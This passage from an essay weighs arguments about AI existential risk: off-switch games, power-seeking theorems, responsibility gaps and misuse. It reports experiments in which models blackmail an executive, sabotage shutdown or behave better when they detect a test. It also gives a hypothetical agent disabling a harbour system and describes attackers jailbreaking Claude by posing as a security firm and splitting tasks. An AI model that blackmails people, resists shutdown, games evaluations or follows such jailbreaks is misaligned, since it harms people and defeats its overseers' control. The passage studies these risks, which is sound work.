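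Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. With a rational human, waiting is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good but might also be bad. This is because the robot can learn something about its own goal from the human's decision. It can learn nothing about its goal from a random shutdown, such as a power cut caused by lightning, so a robot that faces only random shutdowns never gains by waiting for one. The 100-day agent treated shutdown by its owner as a random event of this kind, with a 20 per cent chance of losing 90 days' work.

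The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the human's competence. If the robot is sure that the action is worth 60, waiting has no benefit, and she might stop the action by mistake. If the robot is unsure but she makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 42 − 54*q*. This drops below 30 when she errs more than about 22 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. A machine that rated adults' judgement as poorly would have the same reason to overrule them.

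*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to ask permission but is too inefficient to be of much use. According to later work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), when people make mistakes, a robot with a good model of their preferences can serve them better by departing from their literal instructions. A company that markets its agents on performance would therefore have some commercial reason to make them less deferential.

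The game shows that a goal-directed machine need not resist shutdown, which corrects the more sweeping versions of Omohundro's argument. It helps less with building such a machine, because the proof assumes that the robot already aims at the human's good, which developers find hard to achieve.

### How general is the incentive?

The chess robot and the 100-day agent are single cases. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) aims to prove something about goals in general. Its model has a finite number of states the world can be in and a set of actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

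One definition of a state's power is how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. In this sense, more options mean more power, even before anyone specifies the agent's goal.

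In many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open. Suppose one action leads to shutdown, another lets the agent settle in any of three other states, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. If we assign four different rewards to the four end states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the assignments. In the other three quarters, the optimal policy is to stay on. Turner and colleagues prove that the same tendency holds wherever the options on one side of a choice contain a copy of the options on the other side, plus others. Many environments with a shutdown option have this structure.

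The theorem applies to agents that choose perfectly in a finite model. It counts reward functions but does not show which ones developers are likely to produce. It defines power as having options, which an agent can have without harming anyone. Turner and colleagues make no claims about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts from unknown goals but gets a weaker result. He supposes that a superintelligent agent has desires picked at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices decision theory would favour. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep the agent's desires the same, and choices that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen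 Semler and a colleague, disputes even the tendency to keep one's desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow also objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, an agent whose only desire is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

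The milk errand resembles the job that ends on day 10, but many useful jobs are longer, and people don't assign goals at random. If a dentist asks an agent to keep her appointment book full for years, staying switched on matters a good deal to that goal. Gallow's result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that any superintelligence would resist shutdown by default, but weaker evidence against the worry that agents with long assignments would.

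Thorstad presses a further objection that I would expect many readers to share. 

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that even if power is useful for most goals and most agents pursue some of it, catastrophe requires agents to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad writes that money is useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

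Thorstad accepts that developers will build somewhat misaligned agents, and gives real examples. One agent, whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But these were simple systems. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it rejected it for sound moral reasons.

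He is right that neither the theorem nor the coffee robot shows that machines could cause human extinction. In the 100-day example, giving the owner's wishes a modest weight, equal to 14 tasks, was enough to protect the switch. GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence, because a model's answers about a plan in conversation may differ from its behavior as an agent.

### Do language models maximise anything?

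The 100-day agent compares two totals and takes the larger. A language model need not do this, because neither stage of its training requires it to calculate expected results. Turner himself argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward shapes a system's habits during training and need not become the system's goal. We can therefore infer little about language models directly from a theorem about optimal policies.

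Omohundro expects advanced systems to become maximisers anyway, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up better off. A system that can improve itself would find such faults and remove them when doing so took few enough resources, until it behaved as if it were maximising something. This prediction may be true of systems that redesign themselves, but it is not about the models people use now.

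An agent can resist shutdown without being a maximiser, however. It only has to treat the shutdown as an obstacle to its current task and pick a step that removes it. Experiments can test whether language models do this.

### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested sixteen models from several developers. Each model ran as an email agent at a fictional company and had a harmless business goal. Its emails showed that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In the best-known version, the company's new direction also conflicted with the agent's goal. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

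When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, blackmail almost vanished, as the instrumental argument would predict. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. This is a problem for Thorstad's reliance on what GPT-4o said, since these models could state the moral objection too.

The scenario was artificial, though. The researchers deliberately left the agent few milder options and put the compromising information in plain view. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it stated that the situation was real (55.1 per cent) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5 per cent). Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96 per cent rate therefore applies to one contrived situation and does not show how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary offices.

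Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler test in 2025. A model worked through short maths problems and was warned partway through that the computer would shut down before it could finish. In an early round of 100 runs per model, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 runs and its codex-mini in 12, even though both were explicitly told to allow it. Without that instruction, o3 interfered in 79 runs. A larger Palisade study later that year found that some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs under some wordings of the prompt. Models also interfered more often when the prompt suggested that they would never run again.

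Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance they had reproduced disappeared. This makes a survival instinct an unlikely explanation, and it supports LeCun's view that people can fix such behaviour with the right safeguards. But it also fits the instrumental argument well, because the models interfered with the shutdown in order to finish the maths problems, and the argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct.

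Later models have generally done better on the blackmail scenario. Anthropic's September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recorded very little of this behaviour, but the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with these remarks, misconduct became somewhat more common. A low rate in a well-known scenario could therefore mean that the model has improved, that it recognises the scenario, or both.

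In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained copies of the same language model on three written sets of principles. The first described a generally helpful and harmless assistant. The second described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, with dignity, autonomy and projects of its own. The third described a subordinate that accepts human authority over its goals. They then measured how far each copy endorsed aims such as gaining power or escaping constant monitoring, and how it behaved in simulated tasks. They began with a small model, Mistral-7B, and repeated the main results on two larger ones, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large.

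With more training, the virtuous copies endorsed and acted on more of these aims. The subordinate copies endorsed and acted on them least, but users could more easily get them to help with weapons, crime and misinformation. The virtuous copies did especially well on ordinary safety tests for such misuse.

None of these copies had an evolutionary history, yet some resisted human control much more than others. LeCun and Zador are right that designers can shape a machine's dispositions, but a machine that did not evolve by natural selection is not necessarily docile. Principles that sound admirable can also lead it to resist people.

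### Imitating stories about AI

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Many of the ape researchers believed their animals were using language, and relied on striking anecdotes as evidence. Then Herbert Terrace, who had led the project to teach a chimpanzee called Nim to sign, reviewed the recordings and found that Nim had largely been copying his teachers.

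Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in AI research: memorable single examples, missing control conditions, vague hypotheses, and words like "scheme" that assume a motive nobody has demonstrated. If a researcher tells a model to achieve a goal at all costs and it then breaks a rule, it may have been following the instruction. The criticism applies most strongly to anecdotes. It applies less to the blackmail study, which had control conditions and many runs per model, although the charge that its scenario steered the models towards blackmail still has some merit. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments and don't claim that the risk is imaginary.

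Mitchell suggests that models may be playing rogue AIs from their training data, which would explain much of this evidence. An AI that discovers a guilty secret when it is about to be replaced could come from a thriller, and blackmail would be a likely next step in the story. The suggestion also fits the findings that models resist more when told they will never run again, and that training on a different character changes how a model responds to human control. It fits the maths test less well, because that test offers little story to continue and a clear statement of priorities removed the behaviour. The simpler explanation there is probably that the model has learned to finish its tasks.

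If imitation is even part of the explanation, the argument from evolution has a gap. Language models didn't evolve, but they learned from text written by people who did, and that text is full of fear of death and struggles for power.

A harmful act is no less harmful because the agent is imitating HAL. An executive who receives a blackmail email has the same problem whether the model that sent it was copying a villain, finishing a task or protecting itself. The damage depends on what the agent has access to and on whether anyone stops it in time. Claim (b) is therefore false if it means that only a machine with its own purposes can do serious harm.

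The explanation does affect what to expect next. A model that is playing a part may drop it when the wording changes, and developers may be able to train it to play a better one. A system with a stable reason to avoid shutdown would keep looking for ways to do so in very different settings, including ones nobody had tested. Permanently overpowering humanity would probably take that kind of persistence, though a single destructive act requires much less. These experiments provide little evidence of such persistence, since they mostly involve short episodes and their results change sharply with the prompt.

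## If people build and use AI, are people the real danger?

Many sceptics think the danger from a machine without a will lies with the people who design, sell and use it. This is the second half of claim (c), that harm comes from the people who use AI. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, and Kerstin Dautenhahn, a roboticist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, helped write this idea into a set of rules. In 2010 they joined a group that met under two British research councils to discuss robots.

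In *Principles of robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots and wrote five rules for people instead. They called robots "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools", and held that if a robot's actions break the law, one or more human beings are always responsible, legally and morally. They knew that some robots can learn, and saw this as a reason for designers to think further ahead. Dautenhahn later told TRT World that "Robots are not evil", though she conceded that programmers could make them do evil things.

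The strongest version of the argument is that an AI system has no agency, because it forms no intentions and cannot be held responsible for anything. Its behavior depends on how people designed and trained it, what they asked it to do and what they gave it access to. People could have made each of those choices differently, so every harm can be traced to a person.

Bryson finds the human role in AI worrying. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (2026), she describes experienced agent builders who "gape in horror" as ordinary users hand over passwords and credit cards to systems that nobody has validated. She also objects to people who discuss AI as if someone had discovered it, like a disease or species. Bryson (2025) argues that it is a technology with right and wrong ways to design and use it, and that people using AI often try to avoid responsibility. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for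 its mistakes*, warns that the more we humanise these systems, the more easily their creators can dodge blame.

The answer depends a good deal on what "agency" means. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, requires forethought, intention and self-reflection, which she says machines currently lack. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) treats agency as a kind of process and defines an agent by its internal architecture, a definition that some software may meet. Speakers in the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues left 39.7 per cent of their definitional premises unstated, so two people can easily argue about agency without noticing that they mean different things. Margaryan also writes that AI should remain firmly under human control, which suggests that being a tool does not guarantee such control.

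### The Argument from Human Frailty

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the sceptical view as an argument against spending much on existential risk. By human frailties they mean people's ordinary limitations, such as slow reactions, poor foresight, forgetfulness and selfishness, along with the failings of organisations. A designer may be careless about training data, a user may trust a system too much, and a regulator may put party interests first. The argument has five steps and a conclusion:

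1. Human frailty is a necessary condition of AI posing an existential risk.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
4. People have reason to reduce these frailties anyway, whatever they think about existential risk.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence or other very advanced AI takes over.

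Conclusion: there is little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios.

Few people would dispute premise 4, but premise 5 is doubtful. Having one good way to reduce a risk is no reason to neglect others, unless doing both would take too much money or effort, which a defender of the premise would have to show. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may need to study the disaster scenarios to find out which frailties matter. A fire inspector has to know how smoke spreads to tell that a propped-open door is usually more dangerous than an untidy desk. Similarly, someone who has never considered how an AI system might escape control can't easily judge whether letting an agent copy itself is a minor lapse or a serious one.

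Swoboda and colleagues challenge premise 1 by imagining researchers who work independently and each act reasonably, but whose results turn out to be dangerous in combination. AI systems may also do some of the research, so people don't make some of the decisions that lead to the danger. A defender of the premise can answer that failing to coordinate is a frailty, and so is carelessly delegating research to machines.

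That answer saves premise 1 by making it trivial. If every failure of foresight counts as human frailty, so does every design error, and then frailty is a cause of every harm from any technology, including collapsed bridges and contaminated medicines. The premise would be true whether AI posed little danger or was about to kill everyone, so we can't use it to judge how dangerous AI is. To make it informative, a defender has to name the particular frailties that matter, which probably means studying the scenarios that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

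Premise 2 is also weaker than it looks. Every house fire needs oxygen, but nobody prevents house fires by removing the air, and some human limitations may be almost as hard to remove. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so much about the risk that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, and nobody can yet be sure which. Like Yampolskiy, they also warn that there may be no second chance.

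### Cause, answerability and control

The slogan that people are the real danger merges three questions: who caused a harm, who is answerable for it, and who could have stopped it. People are answerable for a harm if others can rightly demand an explanation from them, blame them or make them pay compensation.

Suppose the director of a laboratory puts off replacing a worn air filter to save money. A contagious virus gets through and infects a technician, who takes a crowded train home before she feels ill. The virus, the filter and the director's decision all contribute to the outbreak that follows. The director is responsible, and perhaps so is an inspector who noticed the filter and said nothing. Either of them could have prevented the leak with a morning's work, but three weeks later, when there are cases in four countries, neither can do anything about the outbreak. It spreads without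 anyone directing it, though health authorities may slow it.

The virus has no intentions and can't be held responsible, so it lacks agency as clearly as any robot does, but it is still out of control. An inquiry could prove the director's guilt without preventing any infections. So even if Bryson and Dautenhahn are right that a human being is always responsible, people could still lose control of an AI system.

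### Guns, shells and agents

Boden and colleagues compare robots with guns and knives. Farmers shoot pests with guns, and a knife can spread butter or stab someone. Most societies ban neither, but they may control them for public safety. The comparison works well when a person uses AI as a tool and controls what happens. A language model can make fraud easier by writing a convincing letter, but the swindler chooses the victim, reads the letter and decides whether to send it. The comparison doesn't justify leaving AI unregulated, since many countries restrict guns as well as punishing murderers. Boden and colleagues want a rule against designing robots mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.

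The comparison with guns fails once an AI system chooses its own means. A gun does nothing until someone pulls the trigger, and that person knows roughly what a bullet does. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps after a single instruction, including some that the user would have forbidden if she had thought of them. Even a harmless request, such as cutting the household bills, could therefore lead it to harm someone the user never meant to hurt.

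Artillery is somewhat closer to an autonomous weapon, because a shell can land off target. The officer who gave the order accepted that risk, so he is responsible if the shell kills the wrong people. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) thinks the same reasoning may cover an autonomous weapon that is merely unpredictable. He doesn't think it covers one that really selects its own targets, because the officer has not chosen whom to attack.

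### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what certain machines do. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. With ordinary products, the operating instructions transfer control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

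Machines that learn while in use complicate this. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. He did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nor can the manufacturer remove such errors, since the system learns by making them. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to take responsibility for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

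Sparrow applies a similar argument to war. He asks who should stand trial if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army of the weapon's limits, and they could not foresee everything it would learn. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon makes sense only if it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because in a just war someone must be accountable for the deaths.

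Critics reply in several ways:

- Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do.
- Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that such systems can act on their own in some sense, but argues that people still use them as instruments.
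- *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls Sparrow's argument incoherent, since a weapon that genuinely made decisions would be responsible for them.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a good answer to the charge of incoherence. The children make real decisions, but they are too young to bear full responsibility, and the adults who send them into battle don't fully control them.

Matthias's lift is an easier case, and here Bryson's complaint about avoiding responsibility seems right. The manufacturer could not have known that this executive would miss this meeting, but it did know that a lift which learns by trial and error would sometimes strand people. Matthias dismisses this statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against errors, but we often blame people for risks they knowingly impose on others. A haulage company that denies its drivers sleep is to blame when one of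 them crashes, even though it couldn't predict which one would. Matthias also assumes that society cannot do without learning machines. If the tower's owners could have installed a simpler lift, they can be held responsible for choosing this one.

Sparrow's case leaves a larger gap in responsibility. A general who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does can resign or accept punishment, but that doesn't make him guilty of a massacre he neither ordered nor foresaw. The law can nearly always hold someone liable, even when it can't find anyone who deserves the blame.

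The loss of control matters more to the question of danger than the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow infer from it. Filling the gap does not restore control, since the general's signature gives nobody a way to recall the weapon. Matthias says supervision often fails because a machine can work too fast for a person to follow or have information that its operator lacks. Some machines are used because no supervisor is available, as in his example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no senior pathologist to check it. Sparrow expects armies to remove human approval because it slows a weapon down and depends on radio links that an enemy can attack.

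Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, argues that if only humans are responsible, a robot that takes over a person's work replaces a responsible agent with a machine that isn't one. For example, a soldier can refuse an order to fire on prisoners. If a machine takes his place, that chance of refusal is lost unless somebody builds in a substitute.

### One death, three versions

An invented case shows how the three questions can have different answers. Ines runs a ferry company that serves an island, and she has an AI agent with access to the internet. One Friday night the agent disables the harbour's scheduling system. Her rival's ferries and the ambulance boat can't sail, and a patient on the island dies. The patient dies in every version of the case, but Ines's instructions to the agent differ.

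In one version, she chooses the target and the means, telling the agent to stop her rival by disabling the harbour system with a password she has stolen. In another, she chooses only the target. She tells the agent to keep her rival from sailing that weekend, and it finds the password and picks the harbour system by itself. In the last, she chooses neither. She asks the agent to fill her boats all summer, and it works out that passengers switch to her when her rival cancels.

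| What Ines chooses | Who or what caused the death? | Who is answerable? | Who could have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and means | Ines's order, which the agent carried out | Ines | Ines, at any time before the agent acted |
| Only the target | Ines's order and the agent's choice of means | Ines, for the attack and for leaving the means open; perhaps also the developer | Ines, if she had asked to see the plan |
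| Neither | The agent's choices, within the broad goal and access that Ines gave it | Ines or the developer, if either was negligent; otherwise perhaps nobody | Ines or the developer, by restricting the agent beforehand; on the night, probably nobody |

Ines appears in every row, so a defender of the slogan can truthfully say that a person was always involved. But her part changes from sabotage to a request that any business owner might make. The threat of prison may deter an Ines who steals passwords, but it won't deter one who only wants full boats, because she doesn't know she is about to do anything wrong. Her best chance to prevent the death also moves back from Friday night to the day she gave the agent its permissions. The Hugging Face break-in resembles the version with the full boats, since OpenAI's agents were pursuing a testing goal when they attacked.

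### Law and policy

Courts can summon only people and the organisations they run, so "people are responsible" is good legal advice even where it describes the danger badly. In a 2017 paper, Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warn that making AI a legal person would create "the ultimate shell company". Ines could then make the agent liable for its actions but give it no money, leaving the patient's family to sue something that cannot pay.

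Boden and colleagues propose a public register of who is responsible for each robot, like Britain's register of car keepers, so that an injured person knows where to start. They would let the designer and user share liability when both contributed to the harm. Bryson reports that the OECD's AI principles are almost identical to the group's rules, and that those principles heavily influenced UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's AI Act. Matthias also wants the responsibility gap closed, and told The Irish Times (2023) that this means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

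Liability, though, pays out only after the harm, and only if there are survivors to sue and a defendant with enough money. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to avoid a disaster costing a hundred times that. For harm on that scale, the law has to bind people earlier, when they decide what an agent can do and whether to release it. Boden and colleagues wanted something similar for robots, with public safety standards and tests that every robot would have to pass before it went on sale.

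## Could AI threaten humanity without acting on its own?

People can do great harm with AI that works as its designers intended, and a safety test before sale might not prevent it. If such harm could endanger humanity, then claim (b), that a machine without genuine autonomy is no threat, is false even if no machine ever resists being switched off.

AI could threaten humanity in three ways without acting on its own. People could use it to attack one another. They could let it make decisions it makes badly, especially in war. Or it could do so much of the world's work that governments and companies no longer need most people and stop serving them.

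### Misuse in biology

Many biosecurity specialists fear that a language model could help an untrained person do work that used to require years of laboratory experience. Models score well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, which are hard to learn from text.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether the help works in practice. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no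 language models. Without being taught how to do the work, both groups had to find out which materials and equipment they needed for five tasks. Together, the tasks imitate, in simplified form, work that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A panel of specialists and forecasters had expected 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, the people with AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

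However, nine successes are too few to rule out much. The margin of error on the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI greatly reducing success or greatly increasing it. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also found signs of a modest benefit from AI. In one of the basic tasks, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. Their best estimate across all the tasks was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no effect.

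The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. But a real attempt would be considerably harder than the trial, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

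### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

More recent evidence comes mainly from the companies that make the models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for deciding how much protection a model needs, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines both. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

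Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This doesn't conflict with the trial, because the CB-1 label is a precaution. Anthropic admits that it is hard to tell with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and applies the protections anyway. They include filters that block dangerous requests in real time and controls on who can have the filters lifted. With these in place, Anthropic rates the remaining risk of catastrophe as low but not negligible.

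It has become harder to judge whether Anthropic's models have crossed the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos 5 model had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By 2 October Anthropic (2026) had also decided that Claude Opus 5.5, its most capable model on general release, had not crossed the threshold. Expert testers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas. It sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made mistakes that users without expertise in the field did not notice.

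Anthropic is judging its own products here, against a threshold it has reworded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company documents, the earlier text was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but read literally, replacing a world-leading specialist is a harder test than helping a team that already has experts. A model could therefore meet the old threshold but not the new one.

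*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees with Anthropic that this model probably falls short of CB-2, but notes that the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic let outsiders check an almost finished version of the model for some other risks, but disclosed no such check for this one. The review also suggests that one automated test gave the model far less to work with than the human participants had, which would make the model look weaker than it is. The public evidence therefore indicates that the model probably can't yet help people make new weapons, but this is less certain than a pass or fail result implies.

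### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a series of cyber attacks that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

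People chose the targets and built the software that ran the agents. They tricked the AI model, Claude, by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences and by splitting each attack into small jobs that looked innocent separately. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of what to take. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

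Critics especially disputed Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Security researchers complained that the company had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that others could use to check its account or look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica why models that often refuse or mislead everyone else would obey attackers so readily. LeCun accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating freely available models out of existence.

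LeCun questions Anthropic's motive, but the company's account includes details that hardly help a sales pitch. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. The lack of technical traces is a better objection, since outsiders have to take the percentage on trust. But even if the percentage is accurate, it measures how much of the work AI did, not who controlled it. An architect who spends ten minutes approving a draughtsman's week of drawings has done very little of the work, but she still decides what gets built. GTG-1002's operators likewise kept control of the important decisions, and AI mainly let them pursue many targets at once with little effort of their own.

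### Which misuses could reach extinction?

Even large-scale espionage leaves its victims alive, but other uses of AI might not. To find out which, Martin sorts disaster scenarios by how they would unfold in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. He wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes. He uses "misuse" for any catastrophe that comes from human decisions about AI rather than from AI acting against its operators, so the term covers wars and careless automation as well as deliberate crimes. The table gives his ratings for the main categories.

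| Category | Example | Severity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Automated command systems turn a crisis into a nuclear war | High | Moderate |
| Totalitarianism | One regime uses AI weapons and surveillance to rule the world permanently | Moderate to high | Low |
| Decay | Failures spread through linked AI systems and society breaks down | Moderate to low | High |

Martin acknowledges that his scores come from intuition, not rigorous analysis. He had little better to work from. In the 2019 survey of researchers that he builds on, the median respondent rated their confidence in their own estimates at 2 out of 7.

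His reasons are more useful than the scores. Severity here means the chance of an existential catastrophe, not just of extinction, so a world dictatorship could score highly without killing most of its subjects, and it might even need them alive. Decay is likely in some form but has no obvious path to the end of humanity. In one of his stories, a computer virus spreads through financial systems, hospitals and defence networks, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services, but society slowly recovers. Martin makes an exception for the spread of very destructive weapons to small groups. War ranks highest because it can directly cause mass death and people have long used new technology to wage it. Whether even the worst weapons could kill everyone depends more on biology and physics than on autonomy.

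Motive also limits who would deliberately use AI to threaten humanity. Governments that go to war almost always want to survive, as do thieves and spies. A few groups have wanted to kill as many people as possible but have so far lacked the means, which is why the CB-1 threshold deserves attention even though the trial found so little effect. Everyone else would threaten humanity only through an escalation that nobody wanted, and the decisions people hand over to machines become important in that case.

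### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons are much older than language models. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can track and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, because a sailor would react too slowly. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitter and then dives into it.

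Sparrow worried that nobody could fairly answer for what such weapons do. The danger to humanity is different, and may arise when two opposing sides both rely on fast automatic systems. In a mild example from the stock market, US share prices fell by about nine per cent on 6 May 2010 and recovered most of the loss within the hour, as automated trading programs reacted to price movements that other programs had helped to cause. None of the programs was designed to crash the market. Unlike missile strikes, trades can be undone, and exchanges, which could also pause trading, later cancelled thousands of the strangest deals.

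Suppose two navies send drones into a disputed strait with orders to fire on anything that behaves like an attacker. One drone mistakes a sharp turn for an attack and fires. The other side's drones, now under real attack, return fire as ordered, and the fleets are at war before either admiral has intervened. A battle confined to the strait wouldn't endanger humanity, but the war would if the countries had nuclear weapons and couldn't stop the fighting in time, or if they had also automated the decisions that came next.

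Martin counts automated strategic command among the technologies that could become dangerous in the medium term, after cyber attacks and biological weapons. He worries that such systems could miscalculate or undermine deterrence. A country that expects its enemy's AI to find and destroy its missiles quickly has a reason to launch them early in a crisis, or to let a machine launch them.

### What Petrov contributed in 1983

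Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to inform his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide on a response. He told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and had faults, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right that the alarm was false. Sunlight on high clouds had registered as rocket launches.

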